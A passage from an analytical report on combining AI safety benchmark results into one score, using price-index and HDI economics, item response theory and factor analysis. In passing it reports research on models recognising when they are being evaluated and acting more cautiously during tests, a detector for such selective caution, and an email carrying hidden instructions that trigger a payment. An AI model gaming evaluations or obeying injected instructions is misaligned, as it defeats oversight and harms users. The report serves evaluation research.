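Honest users behave more like shoppers. If they notice that A makes mistakes in code and use it mostly for medical questions, as in the last row of the table, a score of 11 is nearly twice the actual harm. A fixed set of tasks is harder to defend than a fixed basket of goods because economists know in which direction the basket errs, while safety testers would first need to know what proportion of users are honest.

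Misusers can't always switch to the task where a system is weakest. Someone who wants to make a poison gains nothing from a weakness in a coding tool. Rewording a request is much easier than changing its purpose, so the bias is probably larger among versions of one task than between tasks. This would fit the result for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on the Systemic Risk Index fell by half when only the worst version of each item counted.

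### New goods and new abilities

A price index compares each product's price in two periods, but a product launched this year has a price in only one. In 1940 Hicks suggested filling the gap with what economists now call the reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product. Sales before the launch were zero, so one can treat the product as if it had been on sale at that price. Its launch then counts as a fall from the reservation price to the actual price.

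Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, shows how to calculate this. One first uses sales after the launch to estimate a demand curve,

x = g(p, pₙ, y)

where x is the quantity sold, pₙ the price of the new product, p the prices of everything else and y the buyers' income. The reservation price p* is the value of pₙ at which x is zero. From the same demand curve one can work out y*, the income that buyers would need at the price p* to be as well off as they are now with the product. The ratio y* ÷ y shows how much dearer the same standard of living would be without it.

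Hausman's example is Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989, when it already sold two other kinds of Cheerios. Although the new cereal was only a minor novelty, its reservation price was about twice its actual price. Hausman estimated that ignoring new brands might make the US price index for cereal about 25% too high, or about 20% if the estimate accounts for a company's power to raise the prices of its older brands after a launch.

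These results depend on the shape of the demand curve at prices nobody has paid. *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2019) compares two models of the gain to consumers from new frozen juice products. The gain was about five times as large in a common model with an infinite reservation price as in a more flexible one. *Experimental Economics and the New Goods Problem* (Diewert, Fox and Schreyer, 2019) suggests experiments that measure how much compensation households require to give up a product. All these methods need people who can choose between having the product and going without.

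New abilities create the same gap in a safety score, but there is no such choice to fill it with. Suppose a new version of A is identical to the old one except that it can also pay a company's invoices, with 30 harms per 10,000 uses. The old version couldn't do this at all. Human clerks, in these invented figures, cause 50 harms per 10,000 invoices. With equal weights, the comparison depends on what the tester enters for the old version:

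| Old version's rate for invoices | Score of old version | Score of new version |
|---|---|---|
| None (task left out) | 11 | 11 |
| 0, because it did no harm | 7.3 | 17.3 |
| 50, the clerks' rate | 24 | 17.3 |

The new version is equally safe, more than twice as harmful, or safer, depending on the assumed rate. The clerks' rate is perhaps the closest equivalent to a reservation price, because it reflects what would happen without the product. That rate makes sense for invoices, which somebody has to pay anyway, but much less sense if the new ability is breaking into computer networks. Most people who would ask for that couldn't have done it before, so a rate of zero is closer to the truth.

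A tester also couldn't estimate a reservation rate of harm from demand. The demand curve for cereal reflects buyers' decisions, but the victims of an attack don't decide how often it happens. For misusers, the curve slopes upward instead of downward, since they use a system more as its harm rate rises.

Hausman (2002) classes the effect of new goods on price indices as first-order, so it can easily outweigh substitution bias. The corresponding problem in AI seems at least as serious, because new models often gain abilities that older ones lacked. However, a tester who thinks of an important new task can still try it on last year's model, provided the developer hasn't withdrawn the model, whereas a statistical agency can't go back and collect last year's price for a product it overlooked.

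### Harms that happen together

A household's total spending is the sum of what it spends on each good. Expected harms add up in the same way, even when they are correlated, so an average score is no harder to calculate than total spending. But an average doesn't measure how many harms happen at once.

Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. If they use unrelated systems and the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more failures in one year is less than one in a million. If they all use the same assistant and share a single flaw, there is a one in 1,000 chance that they all fail together. A health ministry would care about this difference, even if a single clinic might not. But the expected number of failures is one in both cases, so any score based on average harm is the same.

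Some harms arise only when a system combines tasks. An assistant might be safe when it only summarises email or only pays invoices, but dangerous when it does both, because an email with hidden instructions could then trigger a payment. Yu and colleagues mention harms that appear only when several AI agents interact, such as herding, where the agents copy one another. By contrast, bread and butter don't cost far more when bought together than when bought separately, though shops sometimes give discounts on bundles.

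A tester can add each dangerous combination of tasks to the list as a separate task. But twelve tasks form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, so someone must decide which of these to test. This makes choosing reference tasks harder than choosing a basket of goods.

### Training to the test

If a government subsidised the goods in the basket to lower its inflation figure, shoppers would pay less for those goods. But a developer who trains a model on published test prompts may improve the model's score without making anyone safer. If A's developer reduced its failures on the published coding prompts from 20 to 5 per 10,000 and changed nothing else, A would score 3.5 at equal weights and easily beat B, but its users would still suffer 11 harms per 10,000 uses.

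Yu and colleagues connect this risk to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. AILuminate's official prompts are secret for this reason.

Keeping a new test secret doesn't help if a model can recognise it as a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

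The study measured whether models recognise a test, but not whether they behave better during one. A model that did both would look safe on every task in the set, and no choice of weights could correct for that. Goods don't raise this problem, because their prices don't fall when an inspector checks them.

### Indices without market weights

A safety score may have more in common with the indices that rank countries by their development. Ravallion distinguishes measures such as GDP, where economic theory and market prices restrict the choice of components and weights, from what he calls mashup indices, where theory gives little guidance and the producer is more or less free to choose them. AILuminate and the Systemic Risk Index fit the description of a mashup index well.

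The best-known mashup index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It gives equal weight to life expectancy, schooling and income. Ravallion's main complaint is that these weights look harmless only because they apply to rescaled scores. To see what they mean, one has to calculate how much extra income would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year.

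The 2010 Human Development Index implicitly valued an extra year of life expectancy at between $0.50 per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. That edition replaced the arithmetic mean of the three components with a geometric mean, so the same percentage change in any component had the same proportional effect on the index. Zimbabwe's income score was so low that a few cents of income changed it by a large percentage. With its income and schooling unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of more than 150 years to match the score of the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. Ravallion doubts that anyone intended this.

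Under the geometric mean, preventing one medical harm improves A's safety score as much as preventing ten coding harms. For B, with a medical rate of 8 and a coding rate of 10, preventing one medical harm improves the score only as much as preventing 1.25 coding harms. The formula therefore gives a medical harm eight times as much weight, relative to a coding harm, in A as in B. An arithmetic mean at least applies the same trade-off to both.

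Rodríguez (2010), who was head of research for the report that contains the index, defended the new formula in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Its trade-offs, he said, show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries, not what a life is worth. He also thought a country should gain most from improving where it is weakest. The new formula lowered Africa's average only slightly, from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average.

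Ravallion replied that a trade-off is the value an index attaches to one thing relative to another, whether or not anyone uses the index as a complete measure of welfare. His position seems stronger for safety scores, because a hospital that buys whichever assistant scores better acts on the score's trade-offs, even if the designer never meant them as judgments about patients.

Researchers disagree about how much the weights matter in practice. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* finds that the new HDI and the alternatives it examines rank countries in largely the same order. Ravallion's alternative has a correlation of 0.98 with the official index, yet it moves New Zealand from 3rd to 18th and Qatar from 38th to 3rd. Comparisons over time may depend more on the weights. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* finds that more than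 two thirds of the HDI improvements it tested between 1980 and 2013 did not hold under the alternative weights it selected.

Small changes in a score can also have large consequences if money depends on it. The World Bank rates the policies of poor countries and uses the ratings to distribute cheap loans, giving most of the weight to governance. Ravallion recalculated the ratings with equal weights and found a correlation of 0.96 with the actual ones. But the loan formula magnifies differences. The extra weight on governance raised loans by at least 20% for 16 of the 77 countries that received them and cut them by at least 20% for 15. An AI company could lose a contract because its system scored just below a buyer's minimum.

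The comparison with the HDI is also imperfect, because safety testers know better than the HDI's designers what they want to measure. Ravallion finds it unclear what "human development" is supposed to be, so nobody can say whether a given weight is wrong. Safety testers can define a harm and, in principle, count it, although they lack prices to use as weights.

### What happened to Doing Business

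The World Bank's Doing Business index shows what can happen to a ranking that governments care about. It measured how easy it was to run a company, from getting an electricity connection to enforcing a contract, and by 2020 it covered 190 economies. Its staff used standardised cases, much as benchmark designers do. For electricity, they asked local experts how long it would take and how much it would cost to connect a particular kind of warehouse. For years, the index ranked countries by the average of their ranks on ten topics.

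Several governments, including those of India, Russia and Peru, made a higher place in the Doing Business ranking an official goal, according to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), a post by the managing editor of an economics journal. A cabinet minister told Ravallion that his president had ordered him to raise the country's low rank quickly. The minister changed a few laws that the index covered, and the rank improved markedly, but he readily admitted that this was unlikely to do much for the country's development. Training a model on a safety test's published prompts can similarly raise its score without making it much safer.

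Interference with the data ended the report. In the 2018 edition, China was about to fall from 78th place to 85th because, although it had made real progress, countries close to it had made more. Its government had already complained about the rank, and the World Bank was worried about losing Chinese money. Senior managers stopped the report shortly before publication, and staff looked for a way to recalculate the figures and at one point considered data from Macao. China kept 78th place. BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that the Bank later corrected the rank to 85th.

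Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) examined this episode for the Bank's board in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They also examined improper changes to the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The World Bank (2021) released their findings and discontinued the index on September 16, 2021.

Better weights wouldn't have prevented this. China's rank was worth fighting over because it was a single public number and depended on how other countries did. AILuminate's grades have both features. Some of its designers also come from the companies whose products it grades, which gives them expertise but makes independent checks more important.

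Business Ready, the World Bank's replacement report, has no overall score. The Bank publishes separate scores for three broad areas and ten topics, and sorts economies into five equal-sized groups within each. It also publishes the detailed data and the tools to recalculate every result. According to ThePrint, Norman Loayza, one of the Bank's directors, told Reuters that the report doesn't even use the word "rank".

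### In defence of a crude number

The economist Amartya Sen helped to devise the HDI, though he at first saw little merit in it. In the UNDP's *Human Development Report 1999*, he recalled a candid defence of such indices by Mahbub ul Haq, who had started the reports. Haq agreed that the index was crude, but he believed that people would look respectfully at detailed tables and then go back to gross national product because it was convenient. To compete with it, he needed "just one number" that was equally crude but took more account of how people lived.

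Sen came to think ul Haq had been right, because the index got readers interested in the tables behind it. Ravallion criticizes mashup indices but doesn't want to abandon them. He asks their producers to state the trade-offs, test the rankings with other weights, and let users try their own. Conversable Economist regrets the loss of Doing Business for a similar reason. The overall rank was only broadly informative, but readers could look up the individual questions and see where they disagreed.

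This defence applies to AI safety only if readers also look at the results behind the overall score. A hospital that checks an assistant's separate grade for unqualified specialist advice after seeing its overall AILuminate grade has used the score as Sen describes. If the hospital signs the contract based on the overall grade alone, it has accepted a weighting of bad medical advice against every other hazard on the list without knowing what that weighting is.

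## Do safety tests measure one underlying trait?

People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general ability that no single test measures directly. Safety might work the same way. If the systems that refuse to help with weapons also give careful medical advice and write sound code, a statistician could estimate the disposition behind all three from almost any set of tests. The clinic would then only need enough questions to place each assistant on the scale.

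Such a disposition is a latent trait, an unobserved quantity estimated by fitting a statistical model to results on many test items. Several 2026 studies have looked for one in safety test results.

### Inferring a trait from answers

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, links each answer to a trait of whoever gives it. Its two-parameter version is

P(system i answers item j safely) = σ(a_j · (θ_i − b_j)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

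Here θ_i is system i's level of the trait. Item j's difficulty, b_j, is the trait level at which a system answers safely half the time. Its discrimination, a_j, is how sharply the chance of a safe answer rises around that level. On an item of difficulty 0, a system at level 0 answers safely 50% of the time. A system at level 1 does so 62% of the time if the item's discrimination is 0.5 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so an item with the higher discrimination separates the two systems much better.

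The formula makes results on different items comparable. If all discriminations are 1, a system at level 1 answers 88% of easy prompts (difficulty −1) safely but only 27% of hard ones (difficulty 2). Its raw score depends heavily on which prompts it gets, but either result gives an estimated level of 1.

The model also implies that, if all discriminations are positive, a system with more of the trait is more likely to answer safely on each item. Apart from chance, every task and any weighting of the tasks would therefore rank the systems in the same order. The invented assistants A and B can't fit this model, because A is safer in medical advice and B is safer in coding. A statistician who assumed a single trait would have to treat one of these differences as noise.

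The method also weights the items. Once the item parameters are known, the estimate of θ depends on a system's answers only through the sum of a_j over the items it answered safely. Each item's weight is therefore its discrimination, a_j, which reflects how well the item separates the systems in the study, regardless of how severe the harm is. If every system gives the same answer to a prompt, the prompt can't help to rank them and researchers usually drop it, even if that answer would help somebody build a weapon.

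### Counting traits

Factor analysis can check whether one trait is enough to explain the correlations between tests. It takes these correlations, calculated across systems, and looks for a small number of hidden factors that would reproduce them. Each test has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the test reflects that factor. With only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If the observed correlation is close to zero, one factor can't explain both tests.

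Researchers often report how much of the variation between systems the first factor explains, but this share means little without the number of tests. A related method, principal component analysis, illustrates why. It finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between systems. If k tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, this sum explains a share of (1 + (k − 1) · r) ÷ k. The share is 56% for eight tests with a correlation of 0.5, and it is already 50% for two unrelated tests.

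Adding factors to a model always explains more of the data, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. They may measure how far the model's predicted correlations are from the observed ones, or check whether another factor explains more than it would in random data. These methods can point to different numbers of factors. *AI Cartography* (2026), a study of the structure of AI benchmarks, warns that sampling more items would probably favour a more complex model without making that model more likely to be true.

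### Eight benchmarks, at least two traits

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, carried out what they believe is the largest analysis of this kind. They collected answers from up to 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They dropped 188 items that had no valid answers or didn't distinguish between any of the models. For each benchmark, they estimated every model's trait with the two-parameter formula. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score on every remaining item.

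A single factor explains 47% of the variance, two factors explain 69%, and three explain 77%. The single factor fits badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.06, is 0.32. The CFI, another common measure of fit, should exceed 0.95. It is 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How they score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, at the opposite end, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
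| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching fixed phrases |

The most important result for a safety score is that tests of refusal strictness conflict, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores rise when a model refuses harmful requests, and their correlation is 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard scores rise when a model answers such harmless requests, and their correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77.

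A single factor could explain this conflict if OR-Bench-Hard had a negative loading. But truthfulness has a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness, so a model's strictness is almost useless for predicting its truthfulness. Contextual harm is more closely related to strictness, with a correlation of 0.65.

The exact number of factors is uncertain. RMSEA never indicates a close fit, and one version of the comparison with random data supports only two factors. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the individual items directly, one criterion also supported two. They consider the finding of at least two traits robust and use three to describe the results.

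The names of the factors are also uncertain. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench consist of harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. In the table, all four refusal benchmarks use language models as judges, and both contextual-harm benchmarks are scored by searching for fixed phrases. Tests scored the same way may agree partly because they have the same scoring errors, so some of what looks like a trait could be an effect of scoring. The conflict between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard is harder to explain this way, because language models judge both.

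The eight benchmarks have a mean correlation of only 0.10, so a plain average of them is a poor summary of the results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing the scale of OR-Bench-Hard makes combined scores much more coherent. The mean correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard rises from −0.18 to 0.78. When each model is tested on 25 items chosen to suit it, the correlation with the full ranking rises from 0.79 to 0.96. But the reversed score rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness better than it measures safety.

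The method works better for shortening tests and catching odd behaviour. Three fixed tests of 25 items each, less than 2% of the suite, reproduced the order of models on the three traits with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. In another experiment, the researchers told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes only for certain prompts. A model that becomes cautious selectively may fail easy items and pass hard ones. Checking for this pattern caught at least 90% of the selective cases but also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. It caught only 35% of the models that were cautious throughout, but comparing their results with earlier ones caught most of the rest. The experiments don't show whether the method would catch a model trained to avoid detection.

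### One trait per benchmark

Two months earlier, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues assumed a single trait within each of six benchmarks (*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 2026). This doesn't contradict the later result, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also start with one trait per benchmark. They then examine how the benchmarks are related, which Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues did not do.

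The assumption that safety tests measure one underlying trait lets researchers test models with far fewer prompts. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk. Spagliardi and colleagues chose each prompt for a model based on its previous answers. Six prompts per model were enough to rank ten new models almost as the full benchmark did, with an average correlation of 0.91. On three of the other benchmarks, the method reached a correlation of 0.90 with 80% to 95% fewer prompts. On HarmBench, choosing prompts at random worked just as well, and on SafetyBench, random choice reached 0.90 with fewer prompts than their method.

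However, six prompts can't cover 314 categories. The short test works because models that do badly in some categories usually do badly in others. If a model is careful about everything except self-harm, six prompts will probably miss that exception, and a single trait can't represent it. The paper acknowledges that safety may not be one trait, since a model could resist direct harmful requests but obey instructions hidden in a document.

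The trait can also mean different things on different benchmarks. On HarmBench, a model scores as safer if it refuses harmful requests. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that counts a correct answer about biology as unsafe, so a model scores as safer if it knows less. Spagliardi and colleagues call the trait "safety ability" in both cases, but HarmBench mostly reflects propensity and WMDP mostly reflects capability.

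A single trait does help separate models that all look nearly perfect. On Anthropic's benchmark of hostile conversations, 67 of 77 models answer more than 95% of prompts safely. Two models that score 95.7% and 99.9% are almost five units apart on the trait scale. Their failure counts also differ widely, as the first model gives 43 unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts and the second gives one. However, a unit on the trait scale doesn't correspond to any fixed number of harms.

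### Is the common trait just capability?

In 2024, some researchers suspected that many safety tests shared one underlying trait, general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea in *Safetywashing* (2024). They extracted the first principal component from the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics and reading. This component explained 70.8% of the variance, and they used it to give each model a capability score. They then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

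| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

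A company could therefore train a larger model, score better on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The negative correlations are equally a problem for the idea that safety tests measure one trait, because more capable models did worse on some of them.

The choice of metric could matter as much as the subject. Ren and colleagues used the same knowledge test for two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the other measure had a correlation of only 0.20.

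The 70.8% in this study and the 47% in the later one measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that safety has become less unified. The 70.8% describes capability tests, not safety tests. It also comes from a principal component, which captures as much variance as possible, whereas the 47% comes from a factor analysis, which is designed to reproduce the correlations between tests. The studies differ in their number of tests and sample of models, too. The 70.8% shows little more than that the 12 capability tests agreed fairly well with one another. Their average correlation was 0.675, and the formula above turns this into a share of (1 + 11 × 0.675) ÷ 12, or 70%.

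Later work suggests that the link between safety and capability varies widely across tests. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Capability, measured with two knowledge tests, had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With about 40 models, the last two correlations were 0.34 and −0.16, though chance could explain both changes.

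They also found that the metric decides the answer for R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge when the metric covered both kinds of record, but only 0.16 when it covered just the safe ones. The benchmark's own headline metric has a worse problem, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on it, higher than five of the 21 real models.

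Some of the confusion comes from counting inability as safety. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight AI agents that operate phones. General skill had a correlation of 0.91 with whether an agent produced any relevant action at a risky moment, but when an agent did, only 0.24 with whether the action was safe. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 were almost equally good at ordinary phone tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but when they produced a relevant action at a risky moment, Claude's was safe 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent's only 31.4%.

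### Why the trait depends on the tests

A study that looks only at refusals can easily find a single trait. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, mostly the same models at different randomness settings. Models that refused one kind of harmful prompt usually refused the others. The first component was 7.4 times as large as the second, and the team treats a ratio above 3 as a sign of one trait. On a second set of prompts, the ratio was 3.3, which the team calls borderline.

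The paper concludes that safety has mainly one dimension. For harmful requests, this agrees with the high correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores. But the prompts in the analysis don't test truthfulness or whether models answer harmless questions, so it couldn't have found a separate trait for either.

A small example shows how much the mixture of tests matters. Suppose that across a group of systems, medical tests have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, coding tests likewise, and medical tests are unrelated to coding tests. There are thus two equally real traits. These are the first two components for three sets of tests:

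| Medical tests | Coding tests | First component | Second component | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 45% | 45% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 62.5% | 22.5% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 68% | 15% | 4.6 |

With ten medical tests, safety meets the criterion for a single trait, even though the systems haven't changed. But that trait is only carefulness in medicine. By that measure, assistant A ranks as safer than B. With ten coding tests and two medical ones, the main trait would be carefulness in coding, and B would rank as safer. Adding near copies of a test had the same effect on plain averages.

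A careful analyst would still notice the second component in all three rows, so the number of traits is harder to manipulate than the share of variance the first one explains. But with only one coding test, the coding trait would look much like noise, and with none it would disappear. None of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used gives a model tools, so we can't tell from their three factors whether an agent that is strict about harmful requests also resists hidden instructions.

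Broader sets of tests don't always produce more traits, however. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as protecting privacy and resisting harmful instructions from whoever sets the system up. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and one factor explained 60.2% of the variance. This is the best evidence for a general trait, although 24 models are few for 37 behaviours. The main exception was self-preservation, which correlated slightly negatively with some other behaviours. The paper also raises the concern that the general factor may simply reflect capability.

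The correlation between two safety tests also depends on which models are tested. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative. Adding a few models could therefore make a trait inferred from such correlations appear or disappear.

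Correlations between test scores have more reason to depend on the sample in AI than in people, because developers decide what to train a model for. If most developers train for refusals and truthfulness together, the two will be correlated across their models. A new company that trains for only one of them can produce models that don't fit the pattern. Even the item parameters change with the sample, and Spagliardi and colleagues caution against reading them as fixed properties of the prompts.

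### Would a stable trait be enough?

These objections would be weaker if very different sets of tests measured the same trait. Suppose separate teams wrote tests about weapons, medicine, coding and invoices, and each set ranked the same systems in nearly the same order. The choice of set would then matter little, and it would be reasonable to expect the same order on an untested task.

Tests of direct harmful requests do seem to measure something like a single trait. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain different prompts but rank models very similarly. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between a test of harmful agent tasks and a separate jailbreak test. The true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. There is much less evidence that refusals are related to the mistakes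 an assistant makes in legitimate work, which the clinic mostly worries about.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports factors that were stable across models. The study used instructions, examples or further training to make 73 to 89 versions of each of three language models, then measured 19 traits taken from human psychology. The same three factors appeared in all three groups of versions, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means identical and random data rarely exceed 0.58. But two of the three original models are closely related, and because the study used one battery of traits throughout, it doesn't show whether other tests would produce the same factors.

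The propensity battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 could help show whether safety tests measure one underlying trait. It has 8,376 multiple-choice items for 28 propensities, such as risk aversion, altruism and need for power. The items for each propensity span ten situations, including financial advice and cybersecurity, so a tester could check whether a system is equally averse to risk in all of them. The release doesn't include results for any AI system or an analysis of how the 28 propensities are related. A language model wrote the items, and another rated them on a scale from −3 to 3. For 83% of the items, the rating was within one step of the intended level.

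The battery's rubrics also define a range of the trait within which a system should choose correctly, so a system can have too much of the trait as well as too little. In one example, a drone can't lift a beam because it refuses to coordinate with others. In another, a system is too cooperative and risks a crash by taking on most of its partner's files. This approach would suit refusal strictness well, because a lax model fails HarmBench and an overly strict one fails OR-Bench-Hard.

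However, somebody still has to choose the traits and combine them. Experts picked the 28 propensities for their perceived relevance and expect the list to change. The battery has 420 items for cooperativeness but only 48 for conformity, so a plain average over all items would give cooperativeness almost nine times as much weight as conformity. Even if a clinic knew an assistant's level on all 28 propensities, it would still need to find out how each one affects the number of wrong doses and corrupted files.

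## Can a score cover every possible task, by averaging or by taking the worst?

A tester could try to avoid choosing tasks by including every possible one. Nobody could then complain that the list favours one system. The score would be either the average over all tasks or the result on the worst one.

Nobody could run such a test in full. People can combine tasks at will, for example by asking for the solution to an equation as a Latin poem, as Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. The number of test cases needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of features that vary. Ten features with five possible values each give nearly ten million combinations. Testers could still estimate a well-defined score from a sample, even if nobody can calculate it exactly, but defining the score is difficult too.

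### Weighting every task equally

Every task description is a finite text, so in principle one can list all tasks in order of description length, but the list never ends. The weights in an average must add up to 1, so the tasks can't all have equal weight. If each task had the same weight w above zero, the total would pass 1 after a little more than 1/w tasks, and if w were zero, the total would be zero.

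If we instead average over the first n tasks and let n grow, the value at which the average settles can depend on the order of the list. Suppose there are infinitely many medical tasks and infinitely many coding tasks, and the invented assistants have their usual harm rates on all of them. Per 10,000 uses, A causes 2 harms in medicine and 20 in coding, while B causes 8 and 10. If the list alternates between medical and coding tasks, the averages settle at 11 for A and 9 for B. If it has four medical tasks before each coding task, they settle at 5.6 for A and 8.4 for B. B is therefore safer on the first list and A on the second, even though both lists contain the same tasks, each once.

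Limiting the list, for example to tasks described in at most a hundred words, makes equal weights possible again. But then a subject counts for more if people can describe more variants of it, and as we saw, splitting medical advice in two reversed the ranking of A and B.

### Weighting tasks by simplicity

The best-known attempt to average over everything accepts that the weights must be unequal and derives them from a general principle. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine. They describe an agent that interacts with an environment, which can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that a computer could simulate. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

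Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, because the computer that defines K accepts only programs of which none is the beginning of another.

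This ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A basic program that keeps track of which actions have worked well would score higher.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that an intelligent agent should use this principle, so a test should on average reward agents that do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, say the formula may put too much weight on the simplest tasks.

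Legg and Hutter did not propose a measure of safety. The following version, which puts harm in place of reward, is this report's own construction:

H_i = Σ_t 2^(−K(t)) · h_i(t)

Here h_i(t) is the expected harm from system i on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a lower H_i means a safer system. The sum includes every task that a computer could simulate, so nobody has to choose a list of tasks.

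The first difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. In Legg and Hutter's measure, each environment supplies its own reward, and the set of all environments includes some with perverse goals. If each task likewise supplied its own definition of harm, a task in which the wrong dose counts as harmful would have a twin in which the right dose does. An agent that sees its rewards can adapt to a perverse goal, but a medical assistant usually gets no signal that it has hurt somebody, so it would behave identically in both tasks. If it causes harm h in one, it causes 1 − h in the other. The two always add up to 1, so if twins had equal weights, every system would get the same score. Somebody therefore has to decide what harm is, and how bad each kind is, before harm can be summed across tasks.

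Simplicity is also a strange basis for safety weights. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, and it gives a hospital no reason to care more about tasks with short descriptions. Under these weights, a guessing game with two coins would count for far more than prescribing insulin, because the game takes fewer bits to describe. A task that takes 1,000 bits to describe, about as much as a sentence of 125 letters, would have a weight of roughly 10^−301.

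### The reference machine

Even someone who accepts simplicity as the principle has to choose how to measure it, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for checking drug interactions gives medical tasks short descriptions, and one with built-in database tools gives coding tasks short descriptions. In the theory, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter call the one they use to define K the reference machine.

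Suppose for simplicity that medical advice and coding are the only two tasks, with weights rescaled to add up to 1. Only the difference between their description lengths then matters:

| Which task has the shorter description? | Weight on medical advice | Score of A | Score of B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, by 2 bits | 0.20 | 16.4 | 9.6 | B |
| Neither | 0.50 | 11 | 9 | B |
| Medical advice, by 1 bit | 0.67 | 8 | 8.7 | A |
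| Medical advice, by 2 bits | 0.80 | 5.6 | 8.4 | A |

A single bit decides which assistant is safer, and full descriptions of these tasks would run to many thousands of bits.

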